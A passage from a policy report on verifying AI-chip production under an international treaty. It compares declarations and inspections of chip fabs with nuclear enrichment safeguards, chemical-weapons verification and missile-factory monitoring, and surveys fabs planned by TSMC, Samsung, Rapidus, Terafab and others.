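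Taiwan's main reason to accept would be to keep importing chipmaking machines. TSMC could not expand for long without them, and the model treaty would normally deny them to non-members. But chips are Taiwan's strongest claim on other countries' support, and its government would worry about what Beijing could learn, mainly from output and customer records. The technical body could keep those records on site and give the council only totals. Taiwan could also insist on the right to refuse individual inspectors, as states can under nuclear safeguards.

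The parties would also need to agree on what to call Taiwan in its declarations. The 1971 text uses "Republic of China", which Beijing would not accept in a new agreement. The World Trade Organization offers a better model because it admits customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. If a chip treaty let customs territories file declarations, Taipei could report its plants without being called a state.

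TSMC could instead report to the technical body without involving any government. That would avoid the dispute over names, but inspectors would have no legal right to enter and nobody could punish a false return. A three-way agreement between the technical body and the two unofficial offices therefore looks most practical. It depends on Beijing valuing the figures more than keeping Taipei out, which is uncertain.

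### American permissions for foreign plants in China

The United States already collects data on Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China, though they are neither on its territory nor owned by its companies. It can do this because the plants need its permission to import American machines and parts.

Until the end of 2025, several of these plants had open-ended permission as "validated end-users", under a programme that dates from 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* sets out what an applicant must provide, including its ownership, every address it has in the country, the items it wants and their uses. The applicant must also agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Bureau rules require foreign suppliers that use the permission to report, by 15 February each year, the quantity and value of what they shipped to each plant the year before.

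Reviewing a plant in China required the Chinese government's consent as well as the company's. In 2008 the GAO, which audits American agencies for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on reviews under the validated end-user programme, and advised suspending the programme until the department had one. China's commerce ministry agreed to site visits in early 2009, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, committed the bureau to informing the ministry if a review was needed. An ownership rule for chip declarations would face the same obstacle at the Korean-owned plants in Wuxi and Xi'an, because South Korea, like the United States, could not send inspectors there without China's consent.

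In August 2025 the Trump administration called the programme a loophole and announced its end for foreign chipmakers. The administration would license them to run existing fabs but not to expand or upgrade them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). American officials then proposed a "site license" to South Korea. Each company would seek approval for exact quantities of a year's equipment, parts and materials, instead of the estimates used under the old system, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix*.

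The companies objected that they could not know a year ahead which machine would break. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the burden at 495 hours a year, based on 1,000 extra applications at about half an hour each, but this covers only filling in the form, not predicting the repairs. A production declaration would be easier in this respect, since a plant can count last quarter's wafers exactly, but advance notice of a first accelerator wafer would need more flexible dates.

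Washington granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reports that TSMC's Nanjing plant received one too. In November 2026 SK hynix was still negotiating its 2027 permits. It also wanted to fill an empty cleanroom at Dalian with new machines, and argued that this was allowed because it would not construct a new building. Washington appeared to regard the plan as an expansion or upgrade, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026).

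AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Solidigm had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since August, and that income from Dalian was meant to help pay for two plants in New York. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relays Reuters, reports that Solidigm gave up its option on the New York land in early December.

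A treaty that capped capacity would raise the same argument about empty cleanrooms. The annex should therefore record floor space and installed machines separately, so that a state could not fill a declared building with machines and claim that its capacity had not changed.

The American system shows that a foreign government can obtain detailed site data from plants in China for years if the plants need something in return. That data covers the machines and parts entering a plant, whereas a production declaration would cover its chip output. Inspectors could still use the data to calculate a plant's maximum output if Washington were willing to share it.

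### The host declares and the owner's state confirms

A combined rule would require declarations from both the host state and the owner's state, as the chemical convention does for abandoned weapons. The host would declare each plant's address, capacity and output, and give inspectors access. The owner's state would ask the company's head office for a list of its plants worldwide and their combined output, and send this to the technical body. Only the host's figures would count towards the world total, to prevent double counting.

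Suppose the United States declares 60,000 wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab in a quarter, and Taiwan declares 600,000 from TSMC's plants on the island. If TSMC's head office reports 670,000 in total, there is a gap of 10,000 wafers that neither government could have found from its own declaration. The gap might come from differences in when each plant counts a wafer as finished, or from a fab in a third country that nobody declared.

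The rule would work well for Arizona, Texas and Incheon, where the two governments are allies. For Wuxi and Xi'an, South Korea could confirm the totals from head-office accounts without sending anyone to China. Nanjing would need an exception, because Beijing would not accept Taipei's signature on a declaration about the mainland. TSMC could instead send the confirming figure directly to the technical body.

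Confirmation would add little for the 20 to 22 campuses outside China where the host is also the owner's state, because one government would be confirming its own figures. The same is true of every Chinese-owned plant, including SMIC's. The rule is mainly useful for finding undeclared plants abroad, and its value should grow as TSMC, Micron and SK hynix open more plants outside their home countries. It still seems worth adopting, since it requires only one extra return per company.

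The annex would need a default rule for cases where only one of the two states has joined. If the owner's state has not joined, the host's declaration should be enough. If the host has not joined, the owner's state should declare the information held by the company's head office, and the technical body should mark the plant as one it cannot inspect.

Some of the states concerned could try this without waiting for a treaty. Japan and South Korea were among the first signatories of Pax Silica, a group on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. Taiwan took part in the first meeting but did not sign the founding declaration. Members promise to cooperate on secure supply and are not required to report production, but they could agree to exchange production reports on plants such as Samsung's in Texas and Amkor's in Incheon. They would then learn whether head-office figures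 can be matched with plant figures. The exchange would provide less information about plants in Wuxi, Xi'an and Nanjing, because China is not a member and would probably distrust a system designed by a group that wants to depend on it less.

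## Enrichment plants and Schedule 1 chemical facilities as precedents

About 20 uranium enrichment plants, counting pilot plants, are under international safeguards, and states have declared 28 facilities that make the most dangerous chemicals. The registers of chip plants list 27 to 47 campuses worldwide, so a chip inspectorate's list would be about as long. Both older regimes have run for decades and offer evidence of how much a short list helps inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty, which kept American and Soviet inspectors at each other's factory gates for 13 years, also offers such evidence.

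### What enrichment plants declare

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need fuel containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotopes slightly, and a plant connects many centrifuges in groups called cascades to repeat the step. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so an enrichment plant resembles a mixed fab.

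Enrichment plants are a small part of IAEA inspectors' work. In 2024 the agency made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The list of about 20 enrichment plants leaves out Russia's main plants and those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, which are not under safeguards.

The operator of a safeguarded plant declares its design, its inventory and its flows. The design information gives the layout, the capacity, the highest enrichment the plant will produce and the points where inspectors can take measurements. The inventory is the uranium on the site, which the operator checks in full about once a year. The flows are the cylinders of uranium that arrive and leave, each with its weight and enrichment. Inspectors use these figures to draw up a material balance, much like the one for HBM dies.

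Enrichment plant operators measure uranium by weight, so their records of what enters and leaves never match exactly. A plant with a capacity of one million separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort) takes in about 1,300 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 9.2 tonnes of uranium-235. Inspectors expect a measurement error of about 0.2%, or 18 kg, which is well below the 75 kg they regard as a significant diversion of low-enriched uranium. Europe's largest plants have several times that capacity, so a year's error there can exceed 75 kg. Chip plants are easier to check in this respect because inspectors can count dies exactly. Their uncertainty comes from scrap, which enrichment plants produce very little of.

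The balance also cannot detect the enrichment of undeclared uranium, because an operator could feed it in and take out the product without changing the books for the declared uranium. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, or 0.5% of this plant's yearly capacity. To rule out undeclared enrichment, inspectors had to see the centrifuges, but the states that owned the technology did not want them to.

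### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

Centrifuge designs are commercial secrets, and they would also help another country make bomb material. Disputes about access to sensitive areas had held up a standard safeguards approach for over a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). In November 1980, the six states with the technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began a joint project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They needed two and a half years of study to settle on an approach, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984).

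Inspectors check centrifuge enrichment plants under an arrangement called "limited-frequency unannounced access". At a plant with a capacity of up to one million separative work units a year, they may ask to enter the centrifuge hall between four and twelve times a year without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. That gives staff time to cover sensitive parts, but not to rebuild the pipework of a cascade that has been making bomb material. Inspectors walk an agreed route with an escort and look for changes to the pipes. They can also hold a gamma-ray detector against a pipe. A detector designed for this job shows whether the gas inside is highly enriched without revealing anything about the centrifuge.

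*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports the project's conclusion that this access, together with inspection outside the halls, met the IAEA's objectives and minimised the risk to sensitive information. The approach was also meant to apply equally to every holder of the technology, so that no company would have to show more than its competitors.

The participants agreed on the visits without ever settling whether safeguards should deal with undeclared material and activities at all, a question on which the United States disagreed with West Germany and Japan. American and Chinese negotiators might likewise find it easier to agree on the route inspectors take through a fab than on what the visits are meant to detect.

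Much of this would work in a logic fab. Inspectors could arrive unannounced a few times a year, pick lots from the records and put sample wafers into a sealed reader. The reader would compare each wafer with the registered masks and display only "match" or "no match". But a two-hour wait would be too long, because a fab's overhead tracks can carry a box of wafers to another building in minutes, whereas nobody can hide an enrichment cascade in two hours. The fab would have to hand over a fixed copy of its lot records as soon as inspectors reached the gate, so that they could trace anything it moved afterwards.

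### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been working on enrichment in buildings they had never entered, including some at Tuwaitha, where they had regularly visited the declared reactors. In response, the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it describes every building on a nuclear site, reports where companies make centrifuge parts, and reports exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the site, and can swab for traces of uranium.

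The British version of the protocol (UK Government, 2024) also requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its activities to the minimum needed for their purpose. The protocol's managed access rules let a state cover equipment or close off part of a room, but inspectors must still be able to establish that nothing undeclared is going on there.

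Tuwaitha is a good argument for giving chip inspectors access to a whole campus, even if only one building makes accelerators. Reports on lithography and bonding machines could reveal that someone was equipping an undeclared plant, as reports on centrifuge parts do for enrichment. Swab sampling has no equivalent for chips, because a fab that makes accelerators leaves the same residues as one that makes phone processors.

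States can refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA has had no reliable count of the centrifuges Iran has made since.

### Schedule 1 facilities

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. According to UK Government guidance (2016), Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no legitimate use, such as sarin and mustard gas. States may make them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing gas masks. The limits below come from Part VI of the convention's verification annex, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

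| Who makes or holds the chemicals | Limit | Duty to declare |
|---|---|---|
| The state as a whole | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Yes |
| The single small-scale facility | Batch vessels of up to 100 litres each, and 500 litres in total for those over 5 litres | Yes |
| One other facility, for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
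| Laboratories for the same purposes | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps the list of Schedule 1 facilities short by allowing each state only one small-scale facility and limiting any others to producing much smaller amounts. Chip plants are few because they cost so much to build, and no rule stops a company from building another.

The bottom two rows show a good way to write an exemption. The 100 g limit applies to each laboratory, and the one-tonne limit applies to the whole state. A state could split its production among many exempt laboratories, but it would need more than 10,000 of them to reach one tonne. A chip annex could similarly exempt small prototype runs at each fab and cap the exempt total for each state.

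A state must send a description of a new Schedule 1 facility, including diagrams and an equipment list, to the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, 180 days before the facility starts work. It must give the same notice of changes. Each year it reports what the facility made, used and stored, and forecasts the next year's production 90 days before that year begins. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of 24 states met the deadline for their 2026 forecasts. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that the other three, Belgium, Finland and Serbia, filed within five weeks after the deadline.

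A foundry could describe its buildings on that timetable. A yearly forecast of accelerator output would be much less useful because orders change too quickly, and it would also be very valuable to a rival.

The table below combines the OPCW (2025) count of facilities at the end of 2024 with the 2025 inspections from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

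| Type of facility | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |

The plants in the last row make ordinary chemicals, but the convention covers them because many could be adapted to make weapons. Together with the Schedule 2 and 3 sites, they raise the number of listed sites from 28 to 5,502, and inspectors visit only about 4% of those open to inspection each year. The same approach would add far fewer sites for chips, since covering every fab outside China that can make logic at 5 nm or finer, instead of only the actual producers, would add three to six campuses.

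The 11 Schedule 1 inspections in 2024 took 229 inspector-days, or about 21 each. At that rate, visiting every chip campus once a year would take 560 to 980 inspector-days, at most 28% of the 3,530 that the OPCW spent on all its inspections and missions in 2024. Inspectors would learn little from a single visit to a fab that starts new wafers every day, but the inspector time needed for basic site visits would probably not be an obstacle.

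The OPCW's experience of matching declarations is less encouraging. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both sender and receiver reported 28 of them. But of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Most of these discrepancies probably have innocent explanations, such as different ways of measuring a mixture or a shipment that crossed a border at the end of the year, but a diversion could easily go unnoticed among so many.

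Chip companies would have far more than 807 shipments to match, which strengthens the case for serial numbers and for a precise rule on when a delivery counts.

### Inspectors at missile-factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty politically possible. Each side declared its missiles and the sites that held them, and inspections ran from 1988 to 2001.

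Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, in the western Urals, and the Soviets monitored one at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The inspectors stayed outside the production halls, where they measured and weighed vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed missiles inside their canisters, and could have up to eight canisters a year opened.

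Gate monitoring protects secrets well, because inspectors see only what leaves. It worked at Votkinsk because a missile fills a railway wagon. A logic fab's products are far easier to carry out. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 50%, the dies for 5,000 B300s come from 333 wafers, which fit in 14 standard boxes that one van could carry.

A packaging plant would suit this method better because inspectors could X-ray the finished accelerators as they left. The 13 to 18 packaging campuses worldwide would need 390 to 540 inspectors, at 30 per campus. Covering all 27 to 47 chip campuses would take 810 to 1,410 inspectors, most of whom would be posted at gates where they would learn little.

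### The analogy point by point

| | Enrichment | Schedule 1 chemicals | Missile factories | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | About 20 | 28 | One monitored on each side | 27 to 47 campuses |
| Output | Thousands of tonnes a year | At most 1 tonne per state | Few enough to check one by one | Millions of accelerators a year |
| Recognisable? | Yes, by measuring enrichment | Yes, by chemical analysis | Yes, by size and X-ray | Yes as a package with HBM; with difficulty on a wafer |
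| Civilian share | Nearly all | Small | None | Nearly all |
| Commercial secrecy | High | Low | Low, but military secrecy high | Very high |
| Technical change | Slow | Very slow | Slow | New products every year or two |

Chip production most resembles the older regimes in its number of sites, but that number probably matters least. Inspectors could cope with 28 chemical facilities or 47 chip campuses. The regimes differ more in what inspectors have to find at each site.

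Chips differ from uranium and the convention's chemicals most in how quickly they change. Highly enriched uranium is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, and no company can make that definition obsolete. The convention's list of chemicals has hardly changed either. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that states amended Schedule 1 in 2019 for the first time since the convention took effect in 1997. If a chip annex written for Nvidia's A100 and H100 went 22 years without a change, it would end up having to cover products nobody can now describe. The annex would need a technical body that could revise the thresholds about once a year. A veto over each revision, as in the model treaty, would be a serious handicap.

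A worrying diversion of chips would also be a smaller share of output than one of uranium. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes 0.5% of a large plant's yearly work. The 5,000 accelerators in a hidden site would be less than 0.1% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. But a state would gain only a modest data centre from the chips, rather than a bomb, so a chip inspectorate could perhaps tolerate a few losses that a nuclear one could not.

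The share of output that goes to civilian use affects how strictly a treaty can limit production. The convention can hold each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals because industry hardly needs them. Accelerators are the product their makers most want to sell, so a comparable limit would meet fierce opposition. Enrichment is the better precedent because its operators sell nearly all their output to power companies and have worked with inspectors in their halls since the 1980s.

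The enrichment precedent is also the better guide on secrecy. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure. States with centrifuge technology faced this tradeoff over both commercial and military secrets, and they reduced it by deciding in advance what an inspector could see, for how long and with which instrument. A chip fab has more secrets to protect, because it holds its customers' designs as well as its own process. The same method should still work if each customer approves the instrument used on its wafers.

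### Natanz, Fordow and Syria

Officially, Iran had no enrichment plants in July 2002. In August an exile group revealed that Iran was building one at Natanz, and inspectors first saw it the following February. Iran said it had not yet had to declare the plant, because its arrangements with the IAEA required design information only 180 days before uranium arrived. That was correct for the building, but Iran had broken its agreement by using undeclared uranium to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Tests of single machines continued there through 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

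Iran then agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule. The IAEA did not accept that a state could make that change on its own. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building another plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services already knew of it. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

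At both moments, Iran's list was short and left out the site that mattered most. A chip annex should therefore not copy the 180-day rule. The latest sensible time to declare a fab is when its first lithography machine arrives, though the start of construction would be better. A packaging plant takes less time to set up, so its owner should declare it before ordering equipment.

Syria is a worse case. When it joined the convention in 2013, it declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. It then amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and six chemical warfare agents. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors could look for what was still undeclared. The OPCW now believes over 100 locations may have had some part in the programme. Its teams visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026, and at least two might have to be declared.

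Evidence can also disappear once inspectors know about it. In August 2025, former Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When a team arrived in January 2026, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

In these cases, inspectors learned of the hidden sites mostly from exiles, defectors and intelligence services, and never through routine inspection of declared sites. Scher and colleagues allow for this by having the treaty support independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but no member has ever done so, partly because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing. A chip treaty could make such inspections more ordinary by giving each side a small yearly quota that it was expected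 to use.

A packaging line is easier to hide than a leading-edge fab, so the short list of packaging plants is less likely to be complete than the short list of fabs.

### Inspection in Iran in 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, at three enrichment sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). The head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged facilities but to none of the attacked ones.

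In a report to its board early this year, the IAEA (2026) said it had asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for new design information on the damaged plants. According to Briefly's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, inspectors did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had said before the attacks it was setting up at Isfahan. They could not say whether it was operating or held any uranium.

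A new war began at the end of February and lasted about three months, but it did little to change this. Around June, Iran had still not accounted for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to a confidential IAEA report that Reuters saw and Shafaq News relayed. The unverified stock would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but nobody had checked this stock for nearly a year.

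The missing uranium makes an undeclared enrichment plant more dangerous because the plant could be much smaller. Iran Watch estimates that Iran's basic centrifuge produces about 0.8 separative work units (SWU) a year. At that rate, 6,250 centrifuges would need a year to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60% would take roughly 60 SWU, which fewer than 100 centrifuges could supply in a year.

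Stocks of parts could have the same effect on a chip treaty, because a state that had stockpiled enough logic dies and HBM would need only a secret packaging line to make AI chips. Inspectors should count those stocks in the first declaration and keep copies of the delivery records outside the country. The IAEA can say how much uranium is missing in Iran only because its inspectors were tracking it before the attacks.

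## Whether production will stay concentrated

The registers describe the industry in December 2026, but TSMC alone has nearly 20 plants under construction. Whether these will make production less concentrated depends on the measure. It could be the number of companies, whose accounts inspectors have to compare; the number of countries, whose governments have to let them in; the number of sites they have to visit; or the largest producers' share of output, which determines how much they would miss if they could enter only a few sites.

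These measures can move in different directions, as three expected changes in leading-edge logic outside China illustrate:

| Change | Companies | Countries | Campuses | Buildings | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC opens its second Arizona building | Same | Same | Same | +1 | Up |
| TSMC opens a 3 nm fab in Japan | Same | +1 | +1 | +1 | Up |
| Rapidus, a new Japanese company, then starts volume production | +1 | Same | +1 | +1 | Down |

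A company can also keep its share of production while its largest site makes less of its output. TSMC's Fab 18 made roughly three quarters of the world's 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in late 2025. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) forecasts that around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and finer will be in Arizona once the company finishes its announced fabs. If Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Taichung shared the rest equally, each would have about 23%. TSMC might be as dominant as before, but inspectors could no longer learn most of what they needed at one campus.

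### TSMC's new plants

In October, according to 张, Wei said TSMC would build 13 logic and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. 张 and 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) both give a figure of nearly 25 projects. The breakdown adds up to 18 or 19, so "nearly 20" fits better.

TSMC now has about 23 to 25 leading-edge logic and packaging buildings on 11 campuses. The new plants could bring the total to between 41 and 44, though that count may include its car-chip fab in Germany. Most of the new buildings whose locations are public are on existing campuses. The clear exceptions are the 3 nm fab in Japan and a 1.4 nm fab in Taichung. The Taichung fab should start mass production in 2028, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*.

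TSMC's second building in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third should receive its machines in September 2027 and that site preparation for the fourth had begun by July 2026. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). The third building will have taken about 29 months from its ground-breaking in April 2025 to the arrival of its machines, and the second should take about nine months from the arrival of its machines to production. At the same pace, the fifth would start production in early 2030.

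TSMC's full Arizona plan is for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts the fabs and packaging plants together as 12 facilities. TrendForce expects the first six fabs by 2030 and the others later, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the later fabs because their timing depends on demand. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion at the December ceremony, but formal statements did not yet include it.

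Whether TSMC has one campus in Arizona or two depends on how the annex defines a campus. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) describes a North and a South Campus with a "unified 2,000-acre footprint". An inspection agreement for one might not cover the other.

TSMC is also expanding its packaging mostly on one campus. It already had two buildings at Chiayi and started a third in June 2026 on a second 90-hectare tract, according to 赵. The second tract will get three plants, according to the head of Taiwan's science council (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*, 2026). *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a town of about 40,000 people whose sugarcane fields are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

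TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to use Amkor's packaging and testing services in the United States. TSMC also plans two packaging plants of its own in Arizona, and 赵 reports that it has applied for a building permit for the first. Electronics360 gives 2028 as the reported opening date, while *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) gives 2029. Amkor is building a separate campus nearby. Once these plants open, an American declaration could list finished accelerators as well as wafers.

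### Plants planned by other companies

The three HBM suppliers are expanding into more countries. SK hynix is building a memory campus at Yongin in South Korea and plans its stacking plant in Indiana for 2028. Micron is adding HBM capacity in Singapore and Japan, building DRAM fabs in Idaho, and planning to package HBM in the United States. If all of this goes ahead, inspectors will need access in more countries but will still deal with the same three companies.

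Samsung and Intel could gain accelerator orders without building anything. An analyst on TSMC's July call said several American companies were talking to its competitors. Wei replied that it takes about five years to understand a chip manufacturer's process, test it and reach high volume. Intel's fabs are already capable of making accelerators, and a large order would make them actual producers.

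Rapidus, which the Japanese government supports, has built a fab at Chitose in Hokkaido and aims to make 2 nm chips in volume from 2027. It has made working test transistors but has never run a fab at high volume.

The most ambitious newcomer is Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Elon Musk, who runs both parent companies, announced it in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) noted his lack of experience in chip production and his "history of over-promising on goals and timelines". A research fab near Austin would make small batches first, according to Jon Peddie Research. The main plant, in Grimes County, Texas, would make its first chips in late 2027 and reach volume production in 2028. Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) reported that builders had poured concrete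 foundations there by September.

That schedule looks much too fast. At the pace of TSMC's third Arizona building, a plant with newly laid foundations in September 2026 would start production in late 2029. The initial budget also looks small. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) puts it at $16.8 billion, while The Next Web (2026) puts the cost of a 2 nm fab making 100,000 wafers a month at $25–35 billion. If cost rose in proportion to capacity, Terafab's budget would pay for a fab making between 48,000 and 67,000 wafers a month.

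TSMC might run Terafab. According to 张, Wei said in October that the companies were discussing several forms of cooperation but that TSMC would have to operate the factory. If TSMC ran it, the number of companies making leading-edge chips would stay the same.

Terafab would be harder to check than its location on a single site suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that it would combine chip manufacturing, packaging and testing in one operation, and much of its output would go to its owners. The same group could therefore own the fab, the packaging line and the data centre. If the chips used HBM, deliveries of it would be the main record of production from outside the group.

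Chinese officials aim to raise output at 7 nm and 5 nm fivefold in two years, according to TrendForce's summary of a Nikkei report. That would take output from under 20,000 wafers a month to up to 100,000. SMIC could add much of this capacity on its existing campuses, but sanctions give Chinese companies a reason to spread new lines among differently named firms.

The main announced sites outside China are below. Dates are the companies' targets or press estimates for volume production.

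| Site | Company | Work | Expected start | New campus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, two buildings | TSMC | 3 nm logic | 2027 and 2028 | No |
| Phoenix, second building | TSMC | 3 nm logic | 2027 | No |
| Phoenix, third to sixth buildings | TSMC | 2 nm and finer | By 2030 | Depends on definition |
| Taichung | TSMC | 1.4 nm logic | 2028 | Yes |
| Kumamoto, Japan | TSMC | 3 nm logic | 2028 | Yes |
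| Chiayi | TSMC | Packaging | From 2027 | No |
| Phoenix | TSMC | Packaging | 2028–2029 | No |
| Peoria, Arizona | Amkor | Packaging | 2028 | Yes |
| Taylor, Texas | Samsung | 2 nm logic | 2027 at the earliest | Yes |
| Chitose, Japan | Rapidus | 2 nm logic | 2027 | Yes |
| Grimes County, Texas | Tesla and SpaceX | Logic and packaging | 2028 | Yes |
| Yongin, South Korea | SK hynix | DRAM, probably including HBM dies | 2027 | Yes |
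| Indiana | SK hynix | HBM stacking | 2028 | Yes |
| Singapore | Micron | HBM stacking | 2027 | Yes |
| Boise, Idaho | Micron | DRAM, possibly including HBM dies | 2027 | Yes |

### Why sites multiply faster than companies

Cost and experience favour companies that already make advanced chips. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as TSMC's 1.4 nm A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. A new company would also have to match TSMC's yields without its experience. But TSMC can use that experience abroad. The Arizona Commerce Authority says yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab are comparable to those in Taiwan.

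TSMC's success also helps it stay ahead. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) see the company more openly using its lead in technology and scale as bargaining power. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so its output limits how many leading-edge fabs can open. It sold between 40 and 50 machines a year in 2024 and 2025, enough each year for about two fabs with 20 machines each, as in the earlier example. Inspectors with its delivery list would therefore have early notice of nearly every new leading-edge fab outside China. The limit may ease, since an analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028.

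Governments mainly influence where companies build. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* says America's share of world wafer fabrication fell from 37% in 1990 to under 10% in 2024. It describes a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of direct investment. While a company is building new American capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying any new chip tariffs. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

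If TSMC planned American capacity of 100,000 wafers a year, it could import chips equivalent to 250,000 wafers duty-free while building, but only 150,000 once it had finished. To keep the larger allowance without starting another project, it would need American capacity of about 167,000 wafers. The deal therefore rewards TSMC for continuing to build in the United States, which adds more sites owned by the same company.

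Shortages do more to help TSMC's rivals. TSMC cannot package enough accelerators to meet demand, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed competition from Intel's packaging because it would let customers buy more TSMC wafers. Export controls also help TSMC's rivals in China, since Huawei would probably still buy from TSMC if it could.

### Technologies that could move production

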